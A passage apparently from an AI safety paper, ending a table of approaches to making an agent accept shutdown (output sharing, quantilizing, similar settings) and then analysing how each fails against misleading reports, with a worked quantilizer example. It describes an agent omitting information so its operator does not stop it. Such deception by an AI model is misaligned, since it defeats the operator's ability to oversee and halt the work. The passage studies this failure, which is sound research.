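| Sharing output | A fixed relation between the agent's reward and the operator's gain | The measured output includes everything she values, and the agent can't fake it |
| Quantilizing | The rate of harm in ordinary behaviour | That rate is low enough in each new situation, and the agent doesn't make too many choices |
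| Similar settings | The distance from a setting where the agent accepts shutdown | No action has very different effects in the new setting, and no state closely imitates shutdown |

Misleading reports are hard for all of these approaches. If a report persuades the operator to let the agent keep copying, both sides gain from the extra records, so sharing output doesn't discourage misleading her. Suppose one ordinary report in 20 leaves out something that would have made her stop the work. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can make such omissions up to 100 times as likely, which puts the limit on their probability above 1 and makes it useless. With *q* = 0.5 the limit is 1 in 10, but the agent then chooses only from the better half of ordinary reports. To use the theorem about similar settings, the designers would have to know how much more easily the agent's reports persuade her now than they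 did in testing.
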